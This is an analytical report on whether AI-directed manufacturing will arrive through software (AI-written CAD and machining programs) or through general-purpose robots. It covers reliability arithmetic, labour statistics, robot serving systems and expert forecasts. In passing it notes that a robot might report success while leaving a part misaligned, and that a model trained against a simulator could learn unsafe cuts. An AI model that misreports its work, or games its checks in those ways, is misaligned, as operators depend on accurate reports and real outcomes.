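| Job | Robots | Hours | Speed | Success | Human help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens: packing bags in a factory | One pair of arms | Three trials of 30 bags | Up to 1 minute a bag | About 57% (estimate) | Reset after each attempt |
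| Nomagic: picking in a warehouse | Not given | Includes nights and Sundays | Not given | VLA alone below 99.9% | About half the earlier rate |
| Ultra: packing orders in a warehouse | Not given | One full shift | Roughly 125–175 items an hour | Above 85% | 96.4% "autonomy" |
| Weave: folding laundry | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given | Half as many interventions per load after extra pretraining |

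Apart from the Siemens estimate, these are the companies' own figures, and Ultra's speed and success rate come from charts without exact values.

Amazon is working on a larger scale. Its new robot model, FAR-1, has 62 billion parameters and already runs on 500 robots, according to HumanoidMegaHub. Le Monde Informatique's *Amazon dévoile FAR-1, un modèle multimodal dédié à la robotique* (2026) reports that FAR-1 beat GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 on some visual tasks in Amazon's own evaluations. Scores on visual tasks do not measure how often a robot drops a parcel. The 500 robots are also only one in 2,000 of Amazon's fleet, which The Robot Report puts at a million. Many machines in that fleet have a much simpler job, such as carrying heavy inventory across the warehouse.

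Companies may also drop robots they have announced. *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna, Amazon's latest robotics and AI technology* (Greenawalt, 2025) presented Blue Jay, a system of several coordinated arms, in October 2025. According to an update to the same page four months later, Amazon no longer used Blue Jay in its operations, although the underlying technology would still be used elsewhere.

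### How many failures can a factory accept?

A success rate means little without the number of attempts. Suppose a robot on a production line repeats a task every 30 seconds. It performs 960 cycles in an eight-hour shift. If failures are independent, the results are:

| Success per cycle | Average failures per shift | Chance of a shift without failures |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 96 | Practically zero |
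| 99% | 9.6 | 0.006% |
| 99.9% | 0.96 | 38% |
| 99.99% | 0.096 | 91% |

This explains why Nomagic's chief executive calls 99.9% "the cost of being allowed in the building". Markus Wulfmeier, the company's chief scientist, told Kahn that automation often stops making economic sense if a robot needs a person even once an hour. At 120 cycles an hour, one failure an hour means a success rate of about 99.2%. At that pace, a robot with CATL's reported 99% success rate would need help slightly more than once an hour if every failure required a person.

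But some failures waste much more time than others. If a connector misses its socket and the robot tries again, the line may lose one cycle. If the robot drops the connector inside the battery pack, somebody has to stop the line, find the connector and restart the robot. Meanwhile, earlier stations cannot pass their work on and later ones run out of parts. A five-minute stop on a line with 20 stations can waste 100 minutes of working time. Factories can reduce this loss by keeping a few spare parts between stations, but that takes space and money.

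The time that a line loses in a shift is roughly:

lost time = n × (1 − p) × [c × r + (1 − c) × s]

Here n is the number of cycles, p is the success rate and c is the share of failures that the robot corrects by itself. A correction takes time r, and a stop takes time s. Suppose a correction takes 30 seconds and a stop takes five minutes. With a robot that succeeds 99% of the time but never corrects a failure, the line loses 48 minutes a shift, a tenth of its output. If the robot corrects every failure, the line loses only 4.8 minutes, the same as with a robot that succeeds 99.9% of the time and never corrects a failure.

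A robot's ability to recover from failures can therefore be as valuable as a tenfold reduction in them. The intervention rate also indicates a robot's value better than the success rate does, but Nomagic published only the relative change in its intervention rate.

The more robots a line has, the more reliable each one must be. Ten robots in a row, each succeeding 99.9% of the time, would together fail about ten times a shift, as often as a single robot that succeeds 99% of the time.

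Failures matter less in slower work. For the twenty motor brackets, a robot would have to clamp a block 60 times, once for each of three set-ups per bracket. With a 99% success rate, it would probably fail at most once in the whole job, and the mill would lose a few minutes while someone reset the block. But this assumes the robot detects the failure, because if it leaves a block tilted and reports success, the mill will start cutting the tilted block.

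## Who does the physical work if AI designs the part and programs the machine?

For now, people do most of the physical work. In US machine shops, engineers, drafters, technicians and CNC programmers together hold fewer than 5% of the jobs, so most of the work would remain even if AI took over all of theirs. Pallet changers and conventional robots can load machines for hours without help if the parts are predictable, and general-purpose robots have begun to do simple handling. The choice among these options depends partly on software, because a plan derived from a CAD model can guide a worker, a conventional robot or a VLA.

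### The work that remains

Automated design and programming would leave these jobs:

| Job | Machine shop | 3D-printing shop | Assembly plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loading | Clamp the block and turn it over between set-ups | Load plastic, resin or powder | Bring parts to the station and position them |
| Tools | Replace worn cutters and measure the new ones | Replace nozzles and clean the build plate | Change screwdriver bits and grippers |
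| Clearing up | Remove metal chips and top up cutting fluid | Take the part off the plate and remove its supports | Remove packaging and empty trays |
| Finishing | Deburr, polish or send out for coating | Sand surfaces and open up tight holes | Clean, seal and label the product |
| Inspection | Measure the tight dimensions | Check for warping and poor fit | Test the finished product |
| Repair | Clear jams and fix the machine | Unblock nozzles and restart failed prints | Restart the line and rework faulty products |

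Software can get closest to a finished part in 3D printing, which needs no vice and few tool changes. The open-source project text-to-cad lets agents such as Claude Code generate models, check whether they can be made and produce drawings, according to the project's developer, earthtojake, in *Design physical products with AI*. Botmonster Tech's *Ask for a flange and CAD Skills hands you a STEP file* (2026) reports that the project's tools can also slice a part and send the job to a printer on the local network. An agent can therefore start a print from a written description, but a person still has to remove the part from the build plate.

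The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes staffing figures for machine shops and makers of turned parts, screws and bolts. In May 2023, these businesses had 340,520 employees, including:

| Work | Jobs | Share of all jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers, drafters and technicians | 10,610 | 3.1% |
| CNC programmers | 5,600 | 1.6% |
| Machinists | 74,570 | 21.9% |
| CNC operators | 40,520 | 11.9% |
| Assemblers and fabricators | 14,580 | 4.3% |
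| Inspectors, testers and sorters | 14,250 | 4.2% |
| Grinders and polishers, by machine or by hand | 8,730 | 2.6% |
| Labourers and material movers | 8,420 | 2.5% |
| Mechanics and others who maintain the machines | 5,490 | 1.6% |

The first two rows understate how much planning and programming these shops do, since many machinists do both.

Assembly involves much more manual work. Across all US industries, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) counted about 1.8 million assemblers and fabricators in May 2025, or 63 for every CNC programmer. It also counted 597,370 inspectors and related workers.

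An older trade survey, the *Top Shops Executive Summary*, suggests that machines cut metal for about seven hours a day, or 29% of the time. The median machine was in production for 10 hours out of 24 and cut metal for 70% of the time it was running. The median shop scrapped or reworked 2% of its parts, which gives a standard for judging AI systems.

### People following AI instructions

*Rocketsmith* (Pak, Barkley and colleagues, 2026) describes a small test of this arrangement in a field near Pittsburgh in May 2026. A language-model agent designed four hobby rockets using flight-simulation and CAD software, and 3D printers made the main parts. People set the requirements, asked for changes, ran the printers, assembled the rockets and checked them. A few small parts came from outside the system. Before the launch, a safety officer inspected the rockets, and the builders made the changes the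 officer suggested.

All four rockets flew stably, and the team recovered two in reusable condition. Of the other two, one broke apart and one hit the ground at high speed because its parachute never came out. The two rockets that carried altimeters reached 80% and 84% of the height the software had predicted.

Besides doing the manual work, the builders made up for gaps in the instructions by adjusting printed parts that didn't fit together well enough. A person can adjust parts without a new program, which makes people the best choice for prototypes, small batches and products that change often. But such tests are poor evidence of how complete the AI system's instructions were, because the builders may have fixed problems that would have stopped a robot.

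Factory workers already follow instructions that software wrote. Assembly Magazine's *Software Creates Work Instructions From CAD Files* describes BuildOS, a Dirac product that works out the order of assembly from a CAD model and produces text and animations for each step. Another supplier told the magazine that one customer now spends 95% less time on work instructions. This saves engineers time, but assemblers still have to do the same physical work.

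An AI system doesn't need its own factory if it can send files to a contract manufacturer. Customers of online services such as Xometry and Protolabs upload a CAD file, choose a material and receive a price. The manufacturer then plans the machining, writes the programs and does the physical work. A design agent could therefore get a bracket made even if it can't write G-code, as long as the manufacturer accepts the order.

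But a STEP file is usually not enough. Anderson, in *CNC Manufacturing*, advises customers to send a drawing with every model, giving the threads, critical tolerances, material, surface finish and any treatment such as plating or painting. The files needed also depend on the process, and HP Academy's *CAD Files for CNC Production* explains which to send for laser cutting, milling and 3D printing. For the motor bracket, the crucial detail is the 0.025 mm tolerance on the opening. If an agent leaves it out, the supplier may deliver twenty brackets that match the model closely but don't fit the motor.

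Uploading works best for parts that a supplier can make and inspect without knowing much about the rest of the product. The main drawbacks are delivery time and the set-up charge. A $300 set-up charge, for example, adds $15 to each of twenty brackets but $300 to a single one. The buyer also has to assemble the parts or pay someone else to do it.

### Fixed automation

A pallet changer can keep a workshop's mill running after the operator goes home. The operator clamps blocks onto removable plates, called pallets, while the machine cuts something else. When a program finishes, the changer takes the pallet out and puts the next one in. The machine takes new cutters from its own tool store, and a conveyor carries away the chips.

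Fastems' *Do You Know The True Utilization Rate of Your Machine Tools?* puts utilisation at up to 90% with automation, or about 8,000 hours a year, and at most 30% without it. Fastems sells this kind of equipment, so the 90% is best read as what a well-run system can reach. The 30% is more credible because it is close to the trade survey's 29%.

With pallets, the mill could cut the brackets unattended, but only one set-up at a time. Suppose each of the bracket's three set-ups takes 15 minutes to cut and three minutes to load by hand. An operator with enough pallets could load all twenty blocks in an hour, and the mill would then run for five hours. After that, someone would have to turn every block over, which a pallet changer cannot do. If the operator left at six in the evening, the mill would finish the first set-up at eleven and have no more brackets to cut until morning. The shop could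 fill the rest of the night with other parts, or use a five-axis machine, which can tilt the part or the cutter to reach more sides without anyone reclamping the block.

Even a robot that did all the loading perfectly would save little in wages on this order. Loading the three set-ups would take an operator three hours. At the median wage for CNC operators of $24.37 an hour, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, that costs about $73, or less than $4 a bracket. The robot would be more valuable if it turned the blocks over at night, because the mill could then cut for another ten hours.

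An unattended machine also needs a way to deal with faults. If a cutter breaks and nothing detects it, the machine may spoil every remaining part. Shops can add sensors, spare cutters and automatic measurement, but somebody has to choose this equipment and set it up for the specific parts. So fixed automation mainly suits products that a factory will make many times. FANUC's robot-building plant is an extreme case, with a predictable product and a factory designed around it.

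AI-written machine programs suit pallet systems, which can run a different program for each pallet. An AI system could prepare programs for a night's worth of different parts, provided the parts suit the available fixtures and cutters. The programs would have to work without an operator there to notice a strange noise and stop the machine.

### General-purpose robots

General-purpose robots could do the jobs that vary too much for fixed automation. In the cases documented so far, they mostly carry things and repeat one practised task.

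In July 2025, AGIBOT streamed its A2-W robots working in a factory for three hours. They completed two logistics shifts and moved more than 800 boxes between assembly stations in each, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai-made robots become full-time factory workers* (2025). The shifts must have been much shorter than normal, so the box count is better evidence of the robots' speed than of their endurance. Carrying boxes also requires little precision, since a box can usually land a centimetre out of place without harm.

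AGIBOT has since moved on to production lines. *AGIBOT deploys semi-humanoid robots in electronics manufacturing* (Hernández Dalas, 2026) reproduces an announcement that the company's G2 robots work beside people on tablet production lines at the Chinese manufacturer Longcheer. A mixed line is a practical way to introduce robots, because people can keep the difficult steps and take over when a robot gets stuck.

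Robots are also learning finishing work. Gear Technology's *Perceive Understand Perform* reports that a robot arm at the Automate 2026 trade show picked up a metal part and buffed it on a polishing wheel. The arm had learned the movements from human demonstrations and adjusted them by sensing force. Like Axol's deburring of spacers, this was a demonstration rather than production work.

None of these robots had to clamp a block in a vice to within a few hundredths of a millimetre. The Siemens packing trial also shows how badly a pilot can go when the objects are awkward to handle. For now, general-purpose robots best suit work that is repetitive enough to practise, varied enough to make fixed automation expensive, and tolerant of small errors.

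### Turning a CAD model into an assembly plan

All of these options need instructions. In *Assembly planning rethought* (2024), Fraunhofer IPA, a German manufacturing research institute, attributes up to 50% of personnel costs and about 20% of total manufacturing costs to conventional assembly planning. The institute was promoting a company founded there to automate this work, so the estimate may be high. Still, it suggests that software could save a lot of money in assembly without replacing any assemblers.

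Planning is hard because the order of assembly matters and a CAD model doesn't contain it. On the packaging machine, for example, the frame might block the screwdriver once the bracket is in place, so the worker would have to attach the motor first. If parts go on one at a time, even nine parts have 9! = 362,880 possible orders. The geometry rules out most of them, but the planner has to work out which ones.

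C-Infinity sells software called AutoAssembler for this job. According to *AutoAssembler ASI* (Nelaturi and Sage, 2026), it infers from the geometry how parts can move and fit together, which can mean evaluating trillions of spatial relationships in a large product. The company's chief executive, Sai Nelaturi, says in Breaking the Bottleneck's *AI Is Accelerating Design Faster Than We Can Validate It* that conventional calculation decides whether a plan is feasible. Machine learning supplies what geometry cannot, such as a customer's preferred methods and which parts of old plans to reuse. MillBill divides the work similarly.

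The first use for AutoAssembler is handling design changes. If an engineer moves one of the bracket's holes, the software identifies which assembly steps are still valid, replans the rest and updates the instructions. Nelaturi says the hardest case for the method is a product with many versions that keep changing. One product family can have thousands of variants, and a change to a shared part may affect some of their plans but not others. An assembly plan also needs tools, fixtures and workstations, which aren't in the designer's list of parts.

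C-Infinity says early users have cut some planning work from weeks to minutes, and that its customers include some of the world's 100 largest companies. It doesn't name those customers or give an error rate. Nelaturi argues that AI is already making designs easy to generate, and that the new bottleneck is checking which ones a factory can build. Nelaturi sells such checks and so has an interest in making this argument, but the design benchmarks support it, since they rarely test whether anyone could make the parts.

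### Turning a plan into robot movements

A worker can follow the instruction "bolt the bracket to the frame", but a conventional robot needs a program, similar to G-code, that specifies every position and gripper command. A language model can write such a program, though a wrong sign or offset could drive the arm into the machine's door.

AI-written programs could make conventional robots economical for smaller batches, because an engineer would only have to check and test each program. But the robot would still need a gripper that fits the block and a tray that holds each block in a known position. As programming gets cheaper, this physical preparation becomes a larger share of the cost. The main advantage of a general-purpose robot is that it avoids this preparation.

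Some of the information needed to program the robots already exists in the design files. Assembly Magazine reports that workers who build aircraft wiring harnesses repeatedly consult documents to find where each wire starts, ends and runs. The designers already entered all of this in CAD, so a system that programmed robots from CAD data could use it directly. The data would not make it easier to handle the wires, which bend when a gripper picks them up.

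A language model can also decide what the robot should build. Assembly Magazine reports that Kyaw and colleagues used a vision-language model to work out how two types of prefabricated parts, structural pieces and panels, should fit together to form an object. A robot then assembled them. The standard parts made the model's task much easier because it only had to choose where each one went.

*Fabrica* (2025), a system for two robot arms, is the most complete link between CAD and assembly. Given a CAD model of an assembly, it designs a fixture to hold the loose parts where the arms can pick them up, then plans the order of assembly, the grasps and the movements. During insertion, it switches from the planned movements to a learned controller that reacts to what happens. The researchers tested it on seven assemblies of five to nine parts, both in simulation and on real robots.

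Tian (2025), in the thesis behind this work, argues that neither planning nor learning could have produced these results alone. Planning can search through sequences before the robot moves, but it cannot predict exactly how two parts will touch. The learned controller can correct errors of less than a millimetre but does not plan the whole assembly. If this combination also works for larger products, the software route would supply much of what a factory robot needs. But nine parts is far fewer than the hundreds or thousands in many industrial products.

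### Running many robots from one server

The planning model can give a VLA instructions in ordinary language. *ROSA* (Jiang, Clemons and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a planning model breaks the task of packing a kit into steps such as "pick the screw pack". The VLA produces the movements, a safety model checks for people in danger, and a fourth model assesses whether the robot has finished or failed.

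All these models run on shared servers rather than on the robots. The researchers, most of them at Nvidia, note that one of the company's data-centre chips has 29 times the memory bandwidth of a robot's onboard computer from the same generation. Running the models off the robot also saves its battery. The onboard graphics processors (GPUs) in Figure's earlier robot, the Figure 02, could use up to half the power. The robot keeps a small computer to control its motors and stop it safely if the server doesn't respond in time.

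Planning takes time, so the system has to decide how often to do it. If the VLA produces a chunk of movement in time a, the robot carries it out in time t, and the planner takes time b once every H chunks, the robot can complete at most this many chunks a second:

f = 1 ÷ (t + a + b/H)

Suppose t is 0.5 seconds, a is 0.1 and b is 2. A robot that consults the planner before every chunk completes 0.38 chunks a second. If it consults the planner once every 20 chunks, it completes 1.43 a second, nearly four times as many. But it may then follow an outdated plan for about 14 seconds, during which only the safety and progress models can interrupt it.

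On eight GPUs with up to 64 robots, ROSA raised productivity by up to 12.06 times over systems that reserve one or more GPUs for each robot. Much of this gain probably comes from running more robots, since a system with one GPU per robot could run only eight of the 64. The gain was at most 2.44 times over sharing the same servers without ROSA's scheduling. The 64 robots were virtual and replayed recorded observations, although the researchers also tested one real arm. "Productivity" here means actions per second, weighted by the importance of the task, so a robot that fails at its task could score as well as one that succeeds.

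Adamopoulos, Fakhri and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories*, ran eight different VLAs for up to 64 robots on a single server with four GPUs. Their system, Robion, can fit several models on one GPU because a typical VLA needs only about 10 gigabytes of memory, while a large GPU has 80 or more. It can also process one robot's request in the vision-language part of a model, which needs a lot of computation, while another's goes through the action part, which mainly needs fast memory.

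Robion answered at least 98% of requests on time at this load. For a robot that sends two requests a second, a 2% miss rate would mean a late answer about every 25 seconds. Many of these late answers would cause only a brief pause or a jerky movement, but short pauses add up on a busy assembly line.

Shared servers make each robot cheaper to run but don't make it better at its job. With ROSA's example settings, the robot can retry three times before it stops and calls a person. A retry returns the robot to its starting position but doesn't retrieve a block that has fallen behind the vice.

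## Which route will bring AI-directed production sooner?

AI-directed production will probably come sooner through software, because factories already have machines that run programs and people can do the handling. Production without human labour is a separate step that needs robots or other machines to do the manual work. Forecasts of when an economy could run that way range from within ten years to never.

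### The case for software

A CNC mill runs a program from a language model just as it runs one from a programmer. An AI system that writes good programs can therefore direct any mill whose owner allows it, without anyone buying a new machine. *The Industrial Explosion*, a research note from Forethought (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), points out that a developer can run millions of copies of a new AI system almost at once, while building millions of humanoid robots would take years, even with a perfect design.

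Design software's biggest advantage may be in training. A computer can check in minutes whether a CAD program produces a valid solid or whether a toolpath gouges the part. Developers can repeat such checks millions of times without using any metal, and train a model on the attempts that pass. Mathematics shows how fast AI can improve under these conditions. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, recalls that in 2023 a model could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and that in autumn 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem, among the most famous open questions in the field. Practice is slower for robots because, outside simulation, every attempt takes real time and somebody usually has to reset the scene afterwards.

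But machining is harder to check than mathematics. A proof that passes a proof checker is correct, whereas a toolpath that passes MillBill's simulator can still ruin the part. Training against such a simulator could even make programs worse. A model might learn to take very deep cuts because the simulated cutter never bends. To correct this, developers would need measurements of real parts, which they can get only as fast as workshops can cut and inspect metal.

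Customers may also be slow to adopt the software. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in August 2026 that software typically takes 20 years or more to spread widely, even though copies cost nothing to make. Linux, one of the examples, dates from 1991, but Microsoft adopted it only in 2012. AI for machine programming might spread faster, because a shop can add it to the CAM package it already uses, as more than 1,000 shops have done with CloudNC's add-on. Letting an AI system send programs to the mill unreviewed is a bigger change in how a shop works, so Brooks's estimate may fit that step better.

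### The case for robots as the deciding step

Even if AI designed and programmed every part for free, a machinist could load only so many blocks in a day. Output would grow only as fast as the workforce or the number of parts each worker could handle.

This limit matters a great deal to economists who study automation. Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production, so that machines can make more machines, would dramatically raise economic growth even if people still did all the research. Automating research and development alone might not. *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1* uses US government tables of what each industry buys from the others to estimate how large the effect could be. If production needed no human labour, growth would depend on how quickly factories, mines and power plants could reproduce themselves. With current production methods, they could double in about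 a year. *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 3* shortens this to between four and eight months by allowing for changes such as cheaper, shorter-lived equipment. Both estimates assume that labour has already been automated, so they show what robots could be worth but not when they will arrive.

The best reply to this argument is that factories have already automated most of the manual work worth automating. Rivière and Denain, of the research group Epoch AI, describe this view without endorsing it. On this view, narrow automation handles the specialised tasks, people handle the cognitive ones, and few jobs still depend on human dexterity. More dexterous robots would therefore be useful but would not transform manufacturing.

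Some evidence supports this. ABI Research's *Backflipping Robots and the Fevered Dream of Generalist Robotics* says that in most factory robot cells, general-purpose models are only marginally more efficient than conventional programs. However, companies built those cells for tasks that conventional robots do well, so the comparison is weak evidence about the tasks they left to people. The United States also has 1.8 million assemblers and fabricators, which is evidence against the idea that few manual bottlenecks remain.

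Rivière and Denain themselves raise two counterarguments. Cheaper, more general robots could automate operations too small to justify a custom line, and it is hard to predict what factories would do with robots far better than today's.

*The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 5* takes the occupations that an economy would need to keep building machines, including mining and construction, and sorts their tasks by what a machine would need in order to do them. More than half of the tasks are either unnecessary in such an economy or could be done by a remote worker. Another 6% consist of operating machines such as cranes, and 8% of looking at or measuring things. The remaining 33% need movement and dexterity, and about half of this manual work is in factories. The percentages are approximate because the categories are the author's own. They suggest that AI could take over most of the tasks without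 robotic hands, but that production without people would also require automating the third that need movement and dexterity.

### One part or ten thousand?

How much each route changes depends on how many pieces a factory makes from the same program. Suppose a part needs 4 hours of design and programming, plus 0.1 hours (six minutes) of handling per piece. For n pieces, design and programming make up this share of the labour:

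share = 4 ÷ (4 + 0.1n)

| Pieces | Design and programming | Handling | Design and programming as a share of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 hours | 0.1 hours | 98% |
| 20 | 4 hours | 2 hours | 67% |
| 40 | 4 hours | 4 hours | 50% |
| 1,000 | 4 hours | 100 hours | 4% |
| 10,000 | 4 hours | 1,000 hours | 0.4% |

If AI did all the design and programming, the labour for a single piece would fall from 4.1 hours to six minutes, but the labour for 10,000 pieces would fall only from 1,004 hours to 1,000. A robot that did all the handling would save six minutes on the single piece and 1,000 hours on the large batch.

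The software route should therefore change prototypes, moulds, custom machinery and replacement parts first. Whether programming or handling takes more time depends on the total number of pieces made over the life of the program, so a shop that repeats an order for twenty brackets every month will soon have spent more time on handling.

It does not follow that general-purpose robots will take over the largest batches, because conventional automation is already good at those. Suppose a general-purpose robot needs 20 hours of demonstrations and testing for each new part and then does 90% of the handling. A fixed machine needs 500 hours of engineering and does all of it. In hours of human work, the options cost:

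- **People:** 0.1n
- **General-purpose robot:** 20 + 0.01n
- **Fixed machine:** 500

The robot takes less human work than doing everything by hand for runs of more than about 220 pieces, and the fixed machine takes the least for runs of more than 48,000. These figures are only illustrative, but they show that general-purpose robots are most useful in work such as electronics assembly and packing, where products change too often to justify a dedicated machine.

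Better software would shrink that range. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Manufacturing of the Future Won’t Be Human-Shaped*, most of the cost of installing an industrial robot is set-up rather than the robot. If AI cut the engineering for the fixed machine from 500 hours to 100, the machine would become cheaper than the general-purpose robot at 8,000 pieces instead of 48,000. So the software route can compete with general-purpose robots as well as use them.

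The labour shares also understate how much AI could direct, since a single AI-written program determines how the mill cuts all 10,000 pieces. The factory might want such a program to cut pieces faster, since saving one minute on each would free about 167 hours of machine time.

### What limits growth

| Limit | Software route | Robot route |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Computers can generate designs and toolpaths, but not measurements of real parts | People have to record demonstrations, though recordings of everyday activity help |
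| Reliability | A simulation or a reviewer can catch some errors before cutting | The robot makes its errors during the work, and small failure rates add up |
| Integration | Add-ons fit into existing CAM packages, but agents often fail when they move work between programs | Each workplace needs grippers, cameras and testing |
| Certification | The part can go through its usual inspection, though some customers may want to approve a new process | Robots near people also need safety approval |
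| Capital | Small until the shop needs more machine tools | Robots and the equipment around them |
| Supply | Developers can copy the software almost instantly | Makers need factories and precision parts |

Machines and the people who load them may eventually be the tightest limit on the software route. If a typical shop's machines cut metal 29% of the time, perfect programs and constant loading could raise output to about three and a half times the present level at the same cutting speeds. Keeping the machines busy would require night-shift workers, pallets or robots, and raising output further would require more machines.

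ABI Research lists unusual situations and gaps in training data as obstacles for robot models, and says the firms that install factory robots don't want to manage such complicated projects. It names loading CNC machines and helping with inspection as the main uses in manufacturing. Robots may therefore enter many workshops by loading the same mills that AI has started to program.

Safety certification is hardest for robots that walk. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks gives a mostly physical explanation. A humanoid balances by pumping energy into its legs, which can strike anyone nearby if it falls. Doubling a robot's height multiplies its mass by eight, and the energy needed for the same movements rises at least as much. Brooks advises people to stay three metres away from a full-sized walking robot and does not expect regulators to approve such robots for shared spaces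 until someone designs a much safer one. A factory can avoid much of this problem by putting the robot behind a barrier, or by using a wheeled robot or a fixed arm. Certification is therefore more likely to restrict where robots work than to keep them out of factories.

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) identifies the reducer as the robot part in shortest supply. A reducer is a set of gears that trades a motor's speed for force at a joint. The paper's reference humanoid contains six planetary reducers, and the world makes about 3 million of these a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids a year if nothing else used them. New factories take six to nine months to build in China at the fastest, and usually two years or more in the West.

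The paper then considers what would happen if robots became able to do most manual work and demand soared at the end of 2027. By the end of 2030, makers could clearly be producing 1.5–3 million humanoids a year. Production of 5–10 million a year is plausible, and more than 15 million would take unusual luck. The scenario keeps human managers in charge and leaves out robots that help build robots, which could speed up production later. It is not a prediction that capable robots will exist by 2027.

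General-purpose models can also run ordinary robotic arms, so the supply of humanoids does not strictly limit the robot route. Makers produced about 570,000 arms in 2025, but on recent trends annual production doubles only every eight years.

### Which route is improving faster?

No test measures both routes on the same scale. MillBill's score is a share of surface area, while a robot's is usually the share of tasks it completes, and neither can be converted into the other. The CAM tests within the software route don't share a scale either, so their results don't give a rate of progress.

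Some robot results are easier to compare over time. Generalist's, for example, rose from 64% to 99% on the same three tasks. In 2025, the roboticist Benjie Holson, who designed the humanoid test described in Scientific American, judged its tasks beyond existing systems. Physical Intelligence demonstrated most of them within a few months, though not reliably. Part 5 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* notes that nobody has yet completed the harder set of tasks that followed. Robots are improving quickly from a low level, at least on tasks that developers choose to practise.

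Davidson and Hadshar try to compare the underlying technologies by cost. AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less, and AI chips double in performance per dollar about every two years. Based partly on falling robot prices, Davidson and Hadshar guess that robot technology doubles in efficiency every one to four years. But cheaper robots are not necessarily more capable, and the ranges overlap, so this is weak evidence that robots will fall further behind AI.

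Production figures are also hard to extrapolate. Denain and Rivière find that humanoid output doubled every six months up to 2025, when makers built about 16,000. They call the trend anomalous because buyers mostly wanted the robots for research or marketing. If the trend continued, makers would build 64,000 in 2026. Reaching that total would take a fourth quarter much stronger than Counterpoint's estimate for the third.

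### What forecasters expect

Davidson and Hadshar expect physical production to accelerate after AI has automated cognitive work. They call this an industrial explosion, in which robot factories eventually build more and better robot factories. In the first stage, human workers wear cameras and microphones, and AI advises each of them in real time and uses what it learns to reorganise the factory. This could begin before robots are good enough to replace anyone, since it requires only better software.

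They estimate that AI direction could double the output of individual workers and triple it again through better-run firms. The number of manual workers could also double as people lose cognitive jobs. Together:

2 × 3 × 2 = 12

They round this to about ten times today's physical output. The estimate seems high for machining, where both the mill and the worker limit output. Better equipment also explains part of the best firms' lead, and the two researchers acknowledge that AI would improve equipment more slowly than planning. Still, a much smaller gain would make it worthwhile for AI to direct human labour.

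Robots come next. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. Davidson and Hadshar think it could double in roughly a year with plenty of AI labour to plan the work, even without better physical technology. They expect between one and five doublings before robots become cheap enough for the growth rate to double. If that took three doublings, the stock would grow eightfold in the first three years and eightfold again in the next year and a half. They give no calendar dates and describe their work as a rough note with uncertain methods.

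The sharpest disagreement is about what comes after AI-directed human labour. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, of the evaluation organisation METR, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee disagree about when AI systems and their machines could keep themselves running and growing if every human died. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within 20 years, with a median of 50 years and a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

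Much of the dispute is about whether software or hardware is holding back today's robots. Cotra thinks software is the bigger problem, so smarter AI could make existing designs useful. Lee thinks the hardware also lacks dexterity and durability. A robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week would not pay for itself, however good its software. Lee adds that much of the knowledge needed to run a chip factory exists only in the heads of its staff. Cotra replies that companies will have a strong incentive to train AI on that knowledge, and that very capable systems could work out the rest by trial and error.

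Remote control partly tests whether a robot's body or its software limits what it can do, because a human takes the software's place. Part 5 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* cites remotely operated robots that cook, load dishwashers and fold laundry, though slowly and clumsily, as evidence that robot bodies can do more than today's software lets them do. But in the Siemens packing trial, operators could not demonstrate the way people curl a bag to fit a box, so bodies and remote controls clearly still matter for awkward objects.

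Brooks makes the most detailed argument that robots' bodies will remain a problem. The skin of a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, but developers who train robots mainly on video collect no touch data. In September 2025, Brooks called it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoids to step into manual workers' existing jobs within decades. His July 2026 update, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, keeps an older forecast that dexterous robot hands will be generally available no earlier than 2030 and, he hopes, by 2040. Brooks's company sells wheeled warehouse robots, which compete with humanoids.

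Part 5 responds that most factory work doesn't need a human hand. People with numb fingertips or simple hook prostheses still manage a wide range of jobs, and a machine can hold a screwdriver without fingers. In reply to a similar point, Brooks has said that people without arms cannot do factory jobs unless someone restructures the work, and that humanoid makers promise no restructuring will be needed. His objection is strong against humanoids as drop-in workers but much weaker against AI-controlled machines in general, since factories restructure work all the time and AI could make the engineering cheaper. Routing cables and working by touch where no camera can see would remain difficult either way.

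In November 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) recorded predictions from two researchers. Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind expects AI to control robots for simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed in 2027. His median date for full automation is 2040. The 13-year gap is a reason not to assume that a robot that folds laundry well is nearly ready for everything else. Daniel Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, as early as 2027, which could speed up robotics a great deal.

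Patel's own forecast that AI will match the best experts in every field by 2030 is based on cognitive work and gives no date for factories. If it is right, it favours the software route first, though such AI could also bring robots sooner. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* objects that many forecasts of this kind assume powerful AI would solve robotics without specifying which problems it would have to solve. Part 5 partly answers this objection by going through the tasks, although its author did not grade each construction job individually.

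### Some production, most production and production without people

AI already directs some production, more widely through software than through robots. Shops use AI to choose machining operations, and hobbyists can print parts that an agent designed. Robots that run general-purpose models also do some paid work, but in fewer kinds of workplace and often with human help. The main change over the next few years will probably be that AI writes entire machining programs for a person to approve, rather than suggesting sections of them.

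AI would direct most production if it made most of the design and process decisions behind most manufactured goods. Software will probably make this possible before robots do, with people, conventional machines and some robots doing the physical work. The 2030s seem plausible for this, but Brooks's 20-year rule would put it in the mid-2040s. Factories would adopt even good software only as their products changed, because they have little reason to replace a proven program for a part they have made for years. Progress in CAD and CAM is also a weaker guide to food or clothing production, which relies little on machine tools.

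It would be longer before general-purpose robots did most of the handling. Billions of people do physical work, and at a constant 10 million robots a year, building a billion would take a century. Production would have to keep growing well beyond Denain and Rivière's 2030 scenario, or each robot would have to do the work of several people.

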